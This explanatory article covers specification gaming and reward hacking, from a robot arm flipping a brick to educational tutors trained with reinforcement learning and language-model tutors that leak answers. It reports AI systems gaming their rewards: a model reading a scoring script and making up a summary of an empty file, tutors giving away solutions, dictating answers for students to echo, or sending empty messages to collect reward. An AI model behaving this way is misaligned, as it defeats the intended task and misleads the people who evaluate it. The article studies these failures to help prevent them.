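# Specification gaming and absurd behaviour by learned systems in education and other applied settings

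## What is specification gaming, and when is an AI system's behaviour absurd?

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that meets the target its designers wrote down but doesn't achieve what they wanted. It happens in systems that learn, where people choose a score and an algorithm finds behaviour that raises it. Sometimes that behaviour is something any sensible person would reject.

In one example from robotics, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) at the AI company DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to pick one Lego Duplo brick off a table and stack it on another. Their paper, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, used reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and the training algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. Reward is a number that the designers' code assigns. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds. The obvious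 scheme, one point for a finished stack and nothing for anything else, failed because an arm that moves at random practically never stacks two bricks and so has no successes to learn from. The researchers therefore rewarded progress as well: 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for raising it at least 3 cm above the table, and the full point for the stack.

While Popov and colleagues were still working out these partial rewards, the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it. The reward for lifting depended on the brick's height, which the code measured from the wrong point. According to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), that point was the brick's bottom face, which is raised off the table when the brick is upside down. The team also saw other similar failures. In one, the arm held on to its brick and never stacked it, because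 it would have stopped earning the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. The learning algorithm itself worked properly, and the stacking policies that the team eventually trained succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

An *objective* is the quantity that training pushes up or down, written so that a computer can calculate it. For the arm it was

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\, r(x_t, u_t)\right]$$

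Here $x_t$ is the situation at step $t$ (the positions of the arm and the bricks), $u_t$ is the movement the arm makes, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a number between zero and one that makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many attempts. The *policy* is the learned rule that picks $u_t$ given $x_t$, and $\theta$ is the set of numbers inside it that training adjusts. The formula has no term for stacking, so the designers can specify what they want only through $r$ and the simulated world in which the arm moves.

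Designers usually give the system a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people care about. The height of the bottom face was a proxy for having picked the brick up. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe the resulting gap with three terms. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the proxy that goes into the system, and the revealed specification is what the system does. The gap can also arise without a machine, as in their example of an office training course. Managers want staff to understand a topic, so they require everyone to attend a yearly session, which staff attend but mostly ignore.

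Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind defined specification gaming as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and most later writers use this definition. They compare gaming to a pupil getting good homework marks by copying from a classmate. They also count more than the reward as part of the specification. For example, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The mistake was an assumption about the simulator's physics that the designer had probably never stated.

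The general pattern is called Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Designers often can't avoid proxies by rewarding only the real goal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a computer game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Success is easy to detect but so rare that a system rewarded only for success gets no feedback to learn from. The Lego bricks posed the same problem. Researchers commonly reward the game score instead, and in a 2021 competition many of the high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters over and over.

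The related term *reward hacking* has no settled meaning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some people use it only for exploits during reinforcement learning, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation, including after training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses specification gaming for the general failure and reward hacking for exploits involving the reward signal or the scoring machinery. Below, reward hacking means specification gaming by a system trained with reinforcement learning.

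Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also offer a usable test, by which an action games the specification if it scores highly in the evaluation and the developers or users did not intend it. An unintended action that scores badly is just a mistake. One of their eight test settings asked language models to complete a batch of small tasks, including summarising an article whose file was empty. The scoring script checked only the format of the answers. In one run, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the empty file, read the scoring script and made up a summary. Every leading model the researchers tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings.

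### Absurd or merely poor

A surprising solution can be a good one. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that broke a rule Go players learn as children. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalling that players thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and good players now know the move. Krakovna and colleagues put this move and the flipped brick at opposite ends of a spectrum, but concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

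The Go move and the flipped brick differ at least in practice, because experts came to accept the move when they looked at it again, and it is hard to imagine anyone who wanted a stack of bricks coming to accept the flip. A definition from education builds on this sort of second look. *Improving Learning Environments*, by Pelánek and Effenberger, proposes that developers of software in which students practise and get feedback should worry less about optimal teaching and more about avoiding "stupidity". The term covers behaviour that is clearly wrong and failures to act that are clearly missed opportunities. Behaviour is "wrong" if it harms long-term learning, either directly or through its effect on motivation or trust. A missed opportunity is something that would significantly improve long-term learning at low cost.

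It is clearly wrong to praise an incorrect answer, or to recommend basic addition to a student who has already solved exercises on logarithms. If a program has feedback messages for rare errors but none for a very common one, that is a missed opportunity.

The most important word in the definition is "clearly". Pelánek and Effenberger require that most human experts would agree that the behaviour is a problem once someone points it out, and that the remedy should be fairly obvious. Much mediocre teaching is not absurd by this standard. For example, a program may leave a slightly wrong interval between two rounds of vocabulary practice, but specialists could argue for a long time over the right one. A student's struggles are also weak evidence of absurdity, because some kinds of difficulty slow students down during practice but leave them with more durable knowledge.

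According to the same paper, this clarity often depends on hindsight. Experts who see statistics on how students fared with each exercise spot problems that they would have missed without the figures. In one of the paper's examples, a developer wants an easy warm-up on comparing fractions and has the computer select the questions that students most often get right. The selection may consist of pairs in which the larger fraction also has the larger numerator, such as 1/5 and 3/4. A child who believes that one need only compare the numerators then gets every answer right, which strengthens the false belief. (The belief fails for 1/2 and 2/5.) Any mathematics teacher will see the fault when someone points it out, but to foresee it, the developer would have had to think of that particular misconception while writing a routine that picks easy questions.

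The flaw in the Lego reward was likewise easier to recognise than to foresee. According to Krakovna and colleagues, a fuller specification would have required the top face of the brick to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. These conditions are so obvious that it takes some effort to think of stating them. A person can recognise the flaw by judging one behaviour on the screen, but foreseeing it would require considering everything the system might do, including things no human would try. So it seems a mistake to infer that designers were careless because a failure is silly, and Pelánek and Effenberger explicitly decline to do so.

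Their definition concerns learning, but it also applies to other fields if long-term learning is replaced with whatever the system is for, such as a patient's health. Because "stupidity" can sound like an insult, they mostly write "undesirable behaviour". The word "absurd" serves the same purpose here. Behaviour is absurd if most competent people would call it clearly wrong once someone has pointed it out. Some cases remain borderline, as with any definition that depends on what most people would say.

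### Where absurd behaviour comes from

Pelánek and Effenberger distinguish between a defect in the software, the behaviour a student sees, and the effect on the student. "Absurd" describes the behaviour but does not specify the defect that caused it. Quite different defects can produce the same behaviour.

A hypothetical reading tutor program listens to children read aloud and chooses their next story. It gives Maya, a nine-year-old who reads fluently, a four-line story about a cat for the twentieth time. A teacher watching would rightly call this absurd, but could not tell from the screen what had gone wrong.

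Perhaps the designers trained the tutor with reinforcement learning and set the reward to the share of words that a child reads correctly. The cat story then earns the highest possible reward, because Maya knows it by heart and gets every word right. This is specification gaming, because the tutor is pursuing a faulty objective well. More training of the same kind will only strengthen the habit, so the designers have to change the reward, perhaps to Maya's accuracy on stories she has not seen before. The new reward would still be a proxy. Pelánek and Effenberger warn that an algorithm that optimises students' later performance within the program may end up avoiding difficult content, and a tutor with the new reward might likewise keep giving Maya new stories that are far too easy for her.

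Or perhaps the designers rewarded real progress in reading from the start, and measured it well, but all the children in the training trials were five-year-old beginners. Suppose that going back to a short, familiar story really did help these children. Every reward the tutor received was then correct, and it learned the policy "choose the short, familiar story", which suited all the children in the trials but does not suit Maya. The tutor learned a wrong rule from adequate feedback. Researchers call one important form of this goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a game-playing agent that learned to go to where a coin had always been, and kept going there after the coin had moved. The remedy for the tutor is to train it with fluent readers too, since the reward was already correct and rewriting it would not help.

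The fault may also lie in the speech recogniser, which may be unable to handle Maya's accent even though the objective and the rule are both fine. It then logs a fluent reading as a string of errors, and the tutor offers what would suit a child who had made them. A database fault that left only one story on the menu would look the same to Maya. These are ordinary malfunctions or gaps in ability, and the fix is to repair or improve the part that failed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) makes the same distinction, using the term "goal misgeneralization" only for systems that keep their abilities but pursue the wrong goal. It classes an inability to pursue the intended goal as a capability failure.

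One way to tell the cases apart is to work out what reward the tutor received for the twentieth reading of the cat story. If the reward was high, the objective is faulty. If it was low, the next step is to check what information the tutor had about Maya. If the tutor had an accurate record of her reading and other stories to offer but still chose the cat story, it has learned a bad rule.

The diagnosis matters because fixing one fault can make another worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point about systems that plan ahead using a learned model of how the world responds to their actions. A more accurate model makes such a system less clumsy in unfamiliar situations, but if its learned standard of what counts as a good result is skewed, the better model also helps it pursue the wrong goal more competently. Similarly, a better speech recogniser solves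 the problem of Maya's accent, but the tutor rewarded for the share of correctly read words will use it to pick out more precisely the stories that each child can already recite.

Real cases can be mixed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that designers may give a system an imperfect goal which the system then also generalises badly. The line between a faulty objective and a malfunction is also not always obvious at first. The Lego case belongs with the faulty objectives. Measuring the brick's height from the wrong point was an ordinary programming slip, but the slip was in the reward, and the arm then did very well by that reward.

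## What does a tutoring program do when it is rewarded for the wrong thing?

Many tutoring programs, like the reading tutor that gave Maya the cat story, choose each teaching action from a fixed list of options such as exercises, hints and words of encouragement. (Tutors built on language models write their own replies and have further problems, covered in the next section.) In 2000 Beck, Woolf and Beal used reinforcement learning to train a program of this kind, rewarding it when students spent less time on each problem. The program succeeded, but this is weak evidence that students learned more, because a tutor can also save time by choosing quick activities that teach little.

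### Teaching as a decision problem

In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson wrote that a theory of instruction needs four ingredients: a model of how students learn, a list of permitted teaching actions, a statement of the objectives, and a scale that assigns a cost to each action and a payoff to each objective achieved. These translate almost directly into reinforcement learning. The *state* $s$ is what the student knows, and $a$ is the teaching action. The model of learning becomes $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that a student in state $s$ moves to $s'$ after action $a$. The costs and payoffs make up the reward $R(s, a)$. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

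Atkinson applied the scheme to German vocabulary. In his model, a student had either not learned a word, learned it temporarily or learned it permanently, and could forget a temporarily learned word. The program earned one point for each word the student had permanently learned by the end, as measured by a delayed test. This reward is sensible because words that a student crams and then forgets earn nothing. The best sequence for a whole course was too hard to compute, so the program looked one step ahead and presented the word the student was most likely to learn permanently.

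Nobody can observe what a student knows, so a tutoring program relies on a student model, the part of the program that estimates it. A common method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats each skill as either learned or unlearned and updates the probability of "learned" after every answer. Many tutors keep setting exercises on a skill until this probability passes 0.95. In terms of rewards, such a tutor earns a point when its *estimate* passes 0.95, but the designer wants it to earn a point for each skill the student has actually learned. These two rewards can favour quite different teaching.

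Suppose a tutor starts with even odds that a student can add fractions. In its student model, students with the skill answer correctly 90% of the time, and the others guess correctly 20% of the time. Each correct answer therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. After two correct answers, the odds are 20.25 to 1, a probability of 0.953, and the tutor earns its point. But if both questions were true-or-false, the chance of a lucky guess was 50%, so each answer should have multiplied the odds by only 1.8, and the correct probability is about 0.76. The tutor can thus earn more by asking questions that are easy to guess. It can also earn the point without teaching anything, because two quiz questions will raise the estimate for a student who already knew the skill. Neither tactic would increase a reward for actual mastery.

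The estimate of mastery can also be too low. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python programming course in which students rarely got a problem right on the first attempt, often because of a punctuation slip rather than a misunderstanding. Standard knowledge tracing would have recorded repeated failures and rated the students as never mastering anything. A tutor that waited for an estimate of 0.95 would then have kept them on the same topic indefinitely.

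### A tutor that learns to encourage

Developers can't easily measure learning while it happens, so they may instead reward *engagement*, or signs that a student is taking part, such as finished tasks or long sessions. Engagement is a reasonable proxy in that students who have stopped paying attention won't learn much, but a poor one in that useful practice can be confusing or tiring.

*Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) describes a simulation built to see what a tutoring program learns from different rewards. The program, SmartTutor, teaches 27 Python concepts to simulated students. On each turn it picks one of eight actions: encourage, explain simply, explain in detail, give a hint, give an example, assess, assign an exercise or set a challenge. It learns with a *contextual bandit*, a simple form of reinforcement learning that estimates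 which action will bring the most reward on the current turn and ignores later turns.

The study compared four versions of the tutoring program. The first was rewarded only for engagement, which the simulation represents as a number that rises or falls after each action. The second was rewarded only for gains in mastery. The third was rewarded for a weighted mix of engagement (0.3), mastery (0.5) and whether the action suited the student's situation (0.2).

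The last version had the same mixed reward and two constraints. It could teach a concept only if the student had reached a set level on its prerequisites. A filter also kept the average mental demand of its actions at about 0.4 or more over any ten turns, on Olukola and Rahimi's scale, where encouragement is 0 and a challenge is 1.

Each version taught struggling, average and advanced students, with ten runs of 150 turns for each type. That makes 4,500 interactions per version and 18,000 in total.

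| Reward | "Encourage" chosen | Total reward per run | Violation score | Severity index | Mastery gain (struggling / average / advanced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 25.8% | 148.84 | 0.645 | 0.645 | 0.011 / 0.013 / 0.013 |
| Mixed | 32.6% | 77.95 | 0.606 | 0.317 | 0.010 / 0.012 / 0.016 |
| Mastery | 1.9% | 47.52 | 0.328 | 0.105 | 0.014 / 0.018 / 0.021 |
| Mixed, with constraints | 12.2% | 64.42 | 0.237 | 0.102 | 0.013 / 0.017 / 0.022 |

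The engagement tutor encouraged students about twice as often as the 12.5% expected if it had picked among its eight actions at random. It spent 69% of its turns on encouragement, hints and simple explanations, and set a challenge on 1.3%. The mastery tutor hardly ever encouraged students but relied heavily on explanation, which took up two-thirds of its turns, and it assigned an exercise on less than 4%.

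Surprisingly, the tutor with the mixed reward, which gave half its weight to mastery, gave encouragement more often than the tutor rewarded only for engagement.

### The mixed reward, worked by hand

Olukola and Rahimi's explanation is that encouragement raises engagement by up to 0.8, more than any other action. Engagement has a weight of 0.3 in the reward, so encouragement can add up to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. When the gain in mastery from teaching is small or uncertain, a dependable 0.24 may be the better choice.

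This sum leaves out two numbers that the same paper gives elsewhere. Before the weights apply, the program multiplies changes in engagement by 3 and changes in mastery by 100. One encouragement is therefore worth

$$0.3 \times 3 \times 0.8 = 0.72$$

and a teaching action that raises mastery by 0.01, the rough size the paper gives for one step, is worth

$$0.5 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 0.50$$

Without the scaling, encouragement would beat the teaching action by 0.24 to 0.005, or 48 to 1, and the tutor would probably do almost nothing else. Scaling reduces the advantage to less than one and a half to one, which the remaining parts of the reward can overturn. If the teaching action also raises engagement by 0.25, it earns another 0.225 and comes out slightly ahead. The third component adds 0.1 for a suitable action and subtracts 0.2 for an unsuitable one, so when teaching is suitable and encouragement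 is not, teaching wins by 0.60 to 0.52.

However, actual gains were usually smaller than 0.01. The mastery tutor's total reward of 47.52 over 150 turns implies an average gain of about 0.003 per turn, which would add only 0.16 to the mixed reward. So a weaker version of the explanation still holds. Encouragement earned the highest reward in many situations, but not all, which is consistent with a tutor that chose it a third of the time.

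The paper also suggests that *any* weight on engagement might be enough to cause the problem, as long as some action raises engagement and teaches nothing. It describes this claim as untested, and the arithmetic makes it doubtful. With mastery multiplied by 200 instead of 100, the teaching action above would have earned 1.00, against 0.72 for encouragement. A smaller engagement weight would have had a similar effect. Encouragement would be sure to earn the most reward only where no action teaches anything, and there it does little harm.

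The engagement tutor's behaviour is harder to explain. If encouragement always raised engagement by the full 0.8, this tutor should have chosen it on every turn and collected 150 × 3 × 0.8 = 360 points. It collected 148.84 and chose hints slightly more often than encouragement. Perhaps the boost is smaller for some students or at some moments, as the paper's description of the simulation implies, or perhaps the algorithm did not find the best policy.

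When Olukola and Rahimi kept the rule about prerequisites but switched off the filter on mental demand, the tutor in some runs relied almost entirely on a single action. One tutor encouraged on 133 of 150 turns, another gave an example on 140, and a third gave a simple explanation on 137. A teacher would find all three absurd, but they probably have different causes. The first may have been exploiting the engagement reward. The other two look more like faulty learning, and Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the algorithm settled on whichever action had earned high rewards early in training. A better reward alone might not fix that problem.

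### The severity index

To compare the tutors, Olukola and Rahimi propose a Reward Hacking Severity Index, which is high when a tutor earns a lot of reward and also breaks pedagogical rules:

$$\text{severity} = \frac{V}{V_{\max}} \times \sqrt{\frac{v_1^2 + v_2^2 + v_3^2}{3}}$$

Here $V$ is the tutor's total reward and $V_{\max}$ is the highest total among the four versions, which was the engagement tutor's. The three $v$ terms are the rates of three violations: the student made too little progress over ten turns, the average mental demand fell below 0.4, or accumulated engagement ran too far ahead of accumulated mastery. For the mixed tutor, these rates were 0.517, 0.580 and 0.704, which give a violation score of 0.606. Its reward was 77.95/148.84 = 0.524 of the maximum, and multiplying this by the violation score gives 0.317.

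The reward ratio is a weak point because the four totals are in different units. The engagement tutor earns 3 points per unit of engagement, and the mastery tutor earns 100 per unit of mastery. If the mastery multiplier were 200, the tutor's best action in each situation would not change, but its index would double from 0.105 to 0.21. The small difference between 0.105 and 0.102 therefore means very little.

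The violation scores avoid this problem. They rank the tutors in the same order, but the engagement and mixed tutors now score almost the same, at 0.645 and 0.606. These scores favour the constrained tutor in another way, because one of the three rules was the demand floor, which that tutor's filter enforced.

In the paper's robustness checks, the engagement tutor had the worst index under all 20 combinations of window length and demand floor. When the floor rose to 0.45, the mastery tutor overtook the constrained tutor for the best index.

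### What the simulation can support

No real students took part. More importantly, Olukola and Rahimi gave encouragement a learning value of exactly zero, so the simulation could not have shown it to be useful. They chose this value as a worst case and acknowledge that a well-timed word of encouragement may keep a struggling student going. The simulation does show that a learning algorithm will often pick an action that is rewarded but teaches nothing.

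The harm was also moderate. Averaged over the three types of student, the engagement tutor produced about 70% as much mastery gain as the mastery tutor. All gains were tiny, at most 0.022 on a scale from zero to one, and no version of the tutor brought a struggling student to mastery of a single concept.

The constrained and mixed tutors did not differ significantly in mastery gain for any type of student, and the paper's tables are inconsistent about which was ahead for struggling and average students. The constraints clearly changed what the tutor did, but the experiment does not establish that they helped the simulated students learn more. The paper argues that the mixed tutor's habits could still harm deeper learning over a longer period, which may be true, but a run of 150 turns is too short to show it.

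### A tutor that favours quizzes

A second simulation leaves forgetting out of its model of learning. *PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026), a work-in-progress paper for the American Society for Engineering Education, describes a tutor trained to choose among teaching, quizzing and reviewing. Each concept had four levels of mastery, from 0 to 3. The tutor lost one point per step, gained one for a correct quiz answer, lost 0.2 for an incorrect one, and gained 500 when the simulated student reached the top level on every concept.

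The trained tutor finished in about 25 or 26 steps, compared with 37 for a fixed cycle of the three actions. Hallmark describes its policy as "quiz-dominant" and contrary to what psychologists know about durable learning. Quizzes made up 36.1% of its actions in one version and 38.6% in another with a more detailed record of the student's knowledge.

If the program chose its three actions equally often, each would make up 33.3% of steps. Quizzes exceed that share by 2.8 percentage points in one version and 5.3 in the other, which is roughly one extra quiz in a run of about 25 steps. "Dominant" seems much too strong a word for this, and an extra quiz is not obviously bad teaching, since recalling an answer is a well-known way to strengthen memory.

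The paper's more useful point is that this tutor could not have learned to space its reviews sensibly, however long it trained, because going back over old material has no special value for simulated students who never forget. The reward might have suited real students well enough, in which case the fault would lie in the simulated ones and would only show when the tutor taught people who forget. Krakovna and colleagues had this sort of case in mind when they counted the simulator as part of the specification. Hallmark therefore proposes adding forgetting to the simulation and rewarding knowledge that lasts.

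### Engagement and learning on real platforms

A companion paper, *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026), looked for a gap between engagement and learning in records of real students. It calls an interaction decoupled if the student answers correctly, which it treats as a sign of engagement, but the platform registers no increase in mastery. On Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese learning site, 90,485 of the 340,988 interactions analysed (26.5%) were decoupled. In XES3G5M, a dataset from a Chinese mathematics platform, 6,269 of 199,605 (3.1%) were.

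The definition includes a lot of harmless practice. A student who has already mastered long division and gets another problem right has no higher level to reach, and a student halfway to the next level may need several more correct answers before the platform records any progress. The two percentages are also hard to compare. Junyi's platform records its own mastery upgrades, but for the Chinese data the researchers estimated mastery from whether answers were correct. A correct answer would therefore almost always count as progress in the Chinese data. The researchers attribute the difference to the two groups of students, but the way mastery was measured could explain much of it.

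The records show that correct answers and recorded progress do not always go together in ordinary use, so a tutor rewarded for correct answers could increase its reward without improving recorded progress. They do not show that a tutor trained for engagement caused this gap.

Olukola and Rahimi also trained tutors on simulations built from these records, and report that constraints raised mastery gains by 18.3% on the Junyi data and 54.0% on the Chinese data. The real records probably had little influence on the second figure, because the unconstrained tutor's scores on the Chinese data match its scores in the paper's purely artificial 15-concept environment to every digit printed for both.

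### Results with real students

Tutoring programs trained with reinforcement learning have often done well when researchers tested them on people. A 2019 review covered 41 experiments comparing a learned teaching policy with other ways of choosing activities. A learned policy did significantly better than every alternative in over half of them, and an alternative did significantly better in only one. *Proactive and Reactive Engagement of Artificial Intelligence Methods for Education* (2023), a broader review, still relies on this result when discussing how to order lessons.

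This record doesn't contradict the simulations, because nearly all of these experiments tested tutors with roughly the right objective, which was how much or how fast students learned. Learned policies also succeeded mostly where learning theory narrowed the problem. In tasks like vocabulary flashcards, where psychologists have good models of forgetting, they won in 11 of 14 experiments. Where topics built on one another, as in a course on fractions, no learned policy beat all the alternatives.

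Weak comparisons explain some of the successes. Of the experiments that found a benefit for at least some students, 71% compared the learned policy only with random choice or with other learned policies, versus 35% of the remaining experiments. Chung and colleagues surveyed the field again for their 2026 paper and still found that most experiments either changed several things at once or used weak comparisons.

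There are exceptions. *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Metacognitive Interventions across Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2023) cites work in which a learned policy beat an expert-designed one. In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023) taught children about volume through a story. In both of their studies, students with the lowest initial scores benefited most.

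*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test with real students, which took place in the free science courses of the CK-12 Foundation, an American non-profit. When a student gets a question wrong, the program shows one piece of help, such as a hint or the definition of a keyword, and asks the student to try again. The researchers used data from a million students to estimate the effects of about 43,000 pieces of help. The help that most improved the second attempt was not always the best for later questions. A tutor rewarded only for the second attempt would therefore sometimes choose help that gets students past the current question but prepares them less well for the next.

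Schmucker and colleagues therefore had their algorithm choose which outcome to train on for each question, with the aim of improving both the second attempt and the rest of the session. In 166,000 live sessions, the resulting tutor did significantly better than one that picked help at random. Random choice is again a modest baseline, but it was fairly safe here because human experts had written all the help. Unlike SmartTutor, this program had no action that was designed to teach nothing.

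Chung and colleagues used a stronger comparison, randomly assigning students at ten Taipei high schools to one of two versions of a five-month Python course. Both groups had the same lessons and the same chatbot for questions. In one version, students worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard, while in the other, a reinforcement-learning algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem. The algorithm estimated each student's starting level, speed of learning and likely ceiling, partly from how seriously the student attempted problems and used the chatbot. It then simulated possible sequences of problems and gave the student the first problem from the best one.

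The adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI help. This result covers 770 of the 1,047 participating students, after exclusions for reasons such as dropping out or cheating. A further analysis suggested that the gain came from greater engagement, but that kind of analysis is less reliable than the randomised comparison.

Engagement rose in Taipei and in the SmartTutor simulation, but for different reasons. The Taipei algorithm chose problems for their expected effect on performance, and students who got suitable problems seem to have worked harder at them. The SmartTutor agent could raise engagement with an action that had no effect on learning. Engagement seems to be a better proxy for learning when a tutor can raise it only by teaching well.

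## Why do conversational AI tutors give away answers and agree with mistakes?

The tutoring programs described so far choose from a fixed list of actions. A conversational tutor writes its own replies using a large language model, a program that has learned to write from vast amounts of text, so it can also state the answer or confirm a student's mistake. It gives answers away mainly because developers build language models to answer questions well, even though doing so can be bad teaching.

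*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student working on 3x + 5 = 20 who asks, "Is x = 2?" The tutor replies that x is 5 and writes out every step. The reply is correct and clear, but it leaves the student nothing to do. A better tutor would ask the student to substitute 2 for x and check whether 3x + 5 equals 20. Researchers call giving the solution away *answer leakage*.

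Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, offer two reasons why language models give away answers by default. First, the text they learn from contains many questions followed directly by answers. Second, developers usually then apply *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare replies and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. People typically judge one reply at a time, so a question that would help the student several turns later looks less helpful than a full solution.

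Some models can avoid helping too much if their instructions are detailed enough. Macina and colleagues tested several models in 100 simulated tutoring situations, once with a plain prompt and once with one that included the marking criteria. For avoiding too much help, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.67 out of 1 with the plain prompt and 0.97 with the criteria. Older models often gave answers away even when their prompts asked them to act as tutors. In tests from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o leaked the solution in 35% of conversations and the open model Qwen2.5-72B in 61%.

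### Rewarding correct answers

Those tests come from *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025), which tried to change the default with reinforcement learning. The tutor was Qwen2.5-7B and the student was Llama-3.1-8B, both fairly small models. The student solved only about a quarter of the mathematics problems on its own, which left room for a tutor to help.

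For each problem, the tutor and the simulated student held eight separate conversations of up to 16 turns. After each conversation, the student tried the same problem eight times, and the share of correct attempts became its solve rate, $r_{\text{sol}}$. An AI judge then read the conversation. One set of instructions asked it whether the tutor had given too much away, and another whether the tutor's style was helpful. The judge answered each twice. If all four verdicts were favourable, $r_{\text{ped}}$ was 1, and otherwise it was 0. Leaving aside small bonuses and penalties for format, the tutor's reward was

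$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{ped}} - 1)$$

A rejected conversation therefore costs the tutor $\lambda$, a penalty weight that the researchers choose.

Suppose a student's solve rate is 0.6 when the tutor guides carefully and 1.0 when it states the answer. With no penalty for leaking ($\lambda = 0$), leaking earns 1.0 and guiding earns 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a leak that the judge catches earns only 0.5, so guiding is better. But if the judge misses three leaks in ten, leaking earns 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average, which is again more than guiding earns. The right penalty therefore depends on how reliable the judge is.

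Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained tutors with several penalty weights and tested them on 500 new problems, with a judge from a different model family.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |

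The prompt instructed the tutor never to reveal the answer, but training without a penalty for leaks tripled the leakage rate because revealing the answer earned more reward. This is a clear case of specification gaming. Larger penalties mostly reduced leakage, but the tutor with $\lambda = 1$ leaked more often (18.4%) than the one with $\lambda = 0.75$.

A low leakage rate doesn't guarantee sensible teaching. In one problem, someone presses the square-root key on a calculator instead of the squaring key and gets 9, and the student has to find what the squaring key would have shown. The number entered was 81, so the answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor trained with $\lambda = 0.75$ said that the correct answer would have been 81, added that it was not giving the answer away, and asked the student for the answer. When the student said 81, the tutor praised the student for working this out on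 its own. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print this conversation as their example of *good* guidance. The wrong number was probably an ordinary mistake, since the tutor should earn nothing when a student repeats it. The tutor's claim that it was not giving the answer away may echo the prompt.

Leakage also appeared in medical teaching. In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor to lead groups of simulated medical students through patients' cases by asking questions. In early experiments, the reward depended heavily on whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, and the tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis too soon. The paper calls this the "spoiler shortcut" but doesn't report how often it happened. The final reward gives separate marks for asking an open question instead of stating the answer, so the tutor loses marks for revealing even a correct diagnosis.

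### Testing what the student wrote

Macina and colleagues argue that the flaw in the 2025 reward is its test. The student retries the same problem while it can still see the tutor's messages, so it can copy any answer the tutor has stated. They instead give the student a new problem that needs the same method, such as finding the sum of the prime factors of 34,034 after a conversation about 85,085. They also replace each of the tutor's messages with the word "hidden", so that only the student's own messages from the conversation remain.

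The reward starts from the learning gain as a share of the room for improvement:

$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{pre}}$ is how often the student solves the new problem without tutoring, and $p_{\text{post}}$ is how often it solves it after the conversation. If the student gets worse, the reward uses the plain difference between the two. The gain counts only if everything the tutor said was correct and the tutor did not give away the solution. An AI judge decides whether each condition is met by a majority of three votes, and a tutor that fails either one gets a fixed reward of −0.2.

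If a tutor guides a student from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5, and the tutor can earn that as its reward. If the tutor gives away the answer and the student goes from 0.2 to 1.0, the gain is (1.0 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 1.0, but the tutor fails the check on handing over the solution and gets −0.2 instead. Guiding therefore earns 0.7 more reward. The guiding tutor's reward would halve to 0.25 if all its messages were twice the allowed length of 150 tokens (words or pieces of words).

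A leak would rarely bring a student to 1.0 on this test, because the leaked answer belongs to a different problem and the student can no longer see it. Even so, when Macina and colleagues trained their smallest tutor without the two checks, it gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% with them. The simulated student's average gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25.

The paper's explanation is that giving away the solution no longer raised the reward but did not lower it either, so training did not remove the habit. If so, the 61% is not really reward hacking, because the tutor could score well without leaking and the reward only failed to discourage something language models already tend to do. The comparison rests on one training run for each version, so the exact difference is uncertain.

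The new test also created loopholes. Because the student's words stay visible, the tutor could state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, which Macina and colleagues call "answer-echo laundering". In other conversations, the tutor wrote empty messages and collected the reward for whatever the student worked out unaided. The researchers read conversations to look for such behaviour, and the judge is now instructed to reject both dictated answers and conversations in which the tutor never tries to teach.

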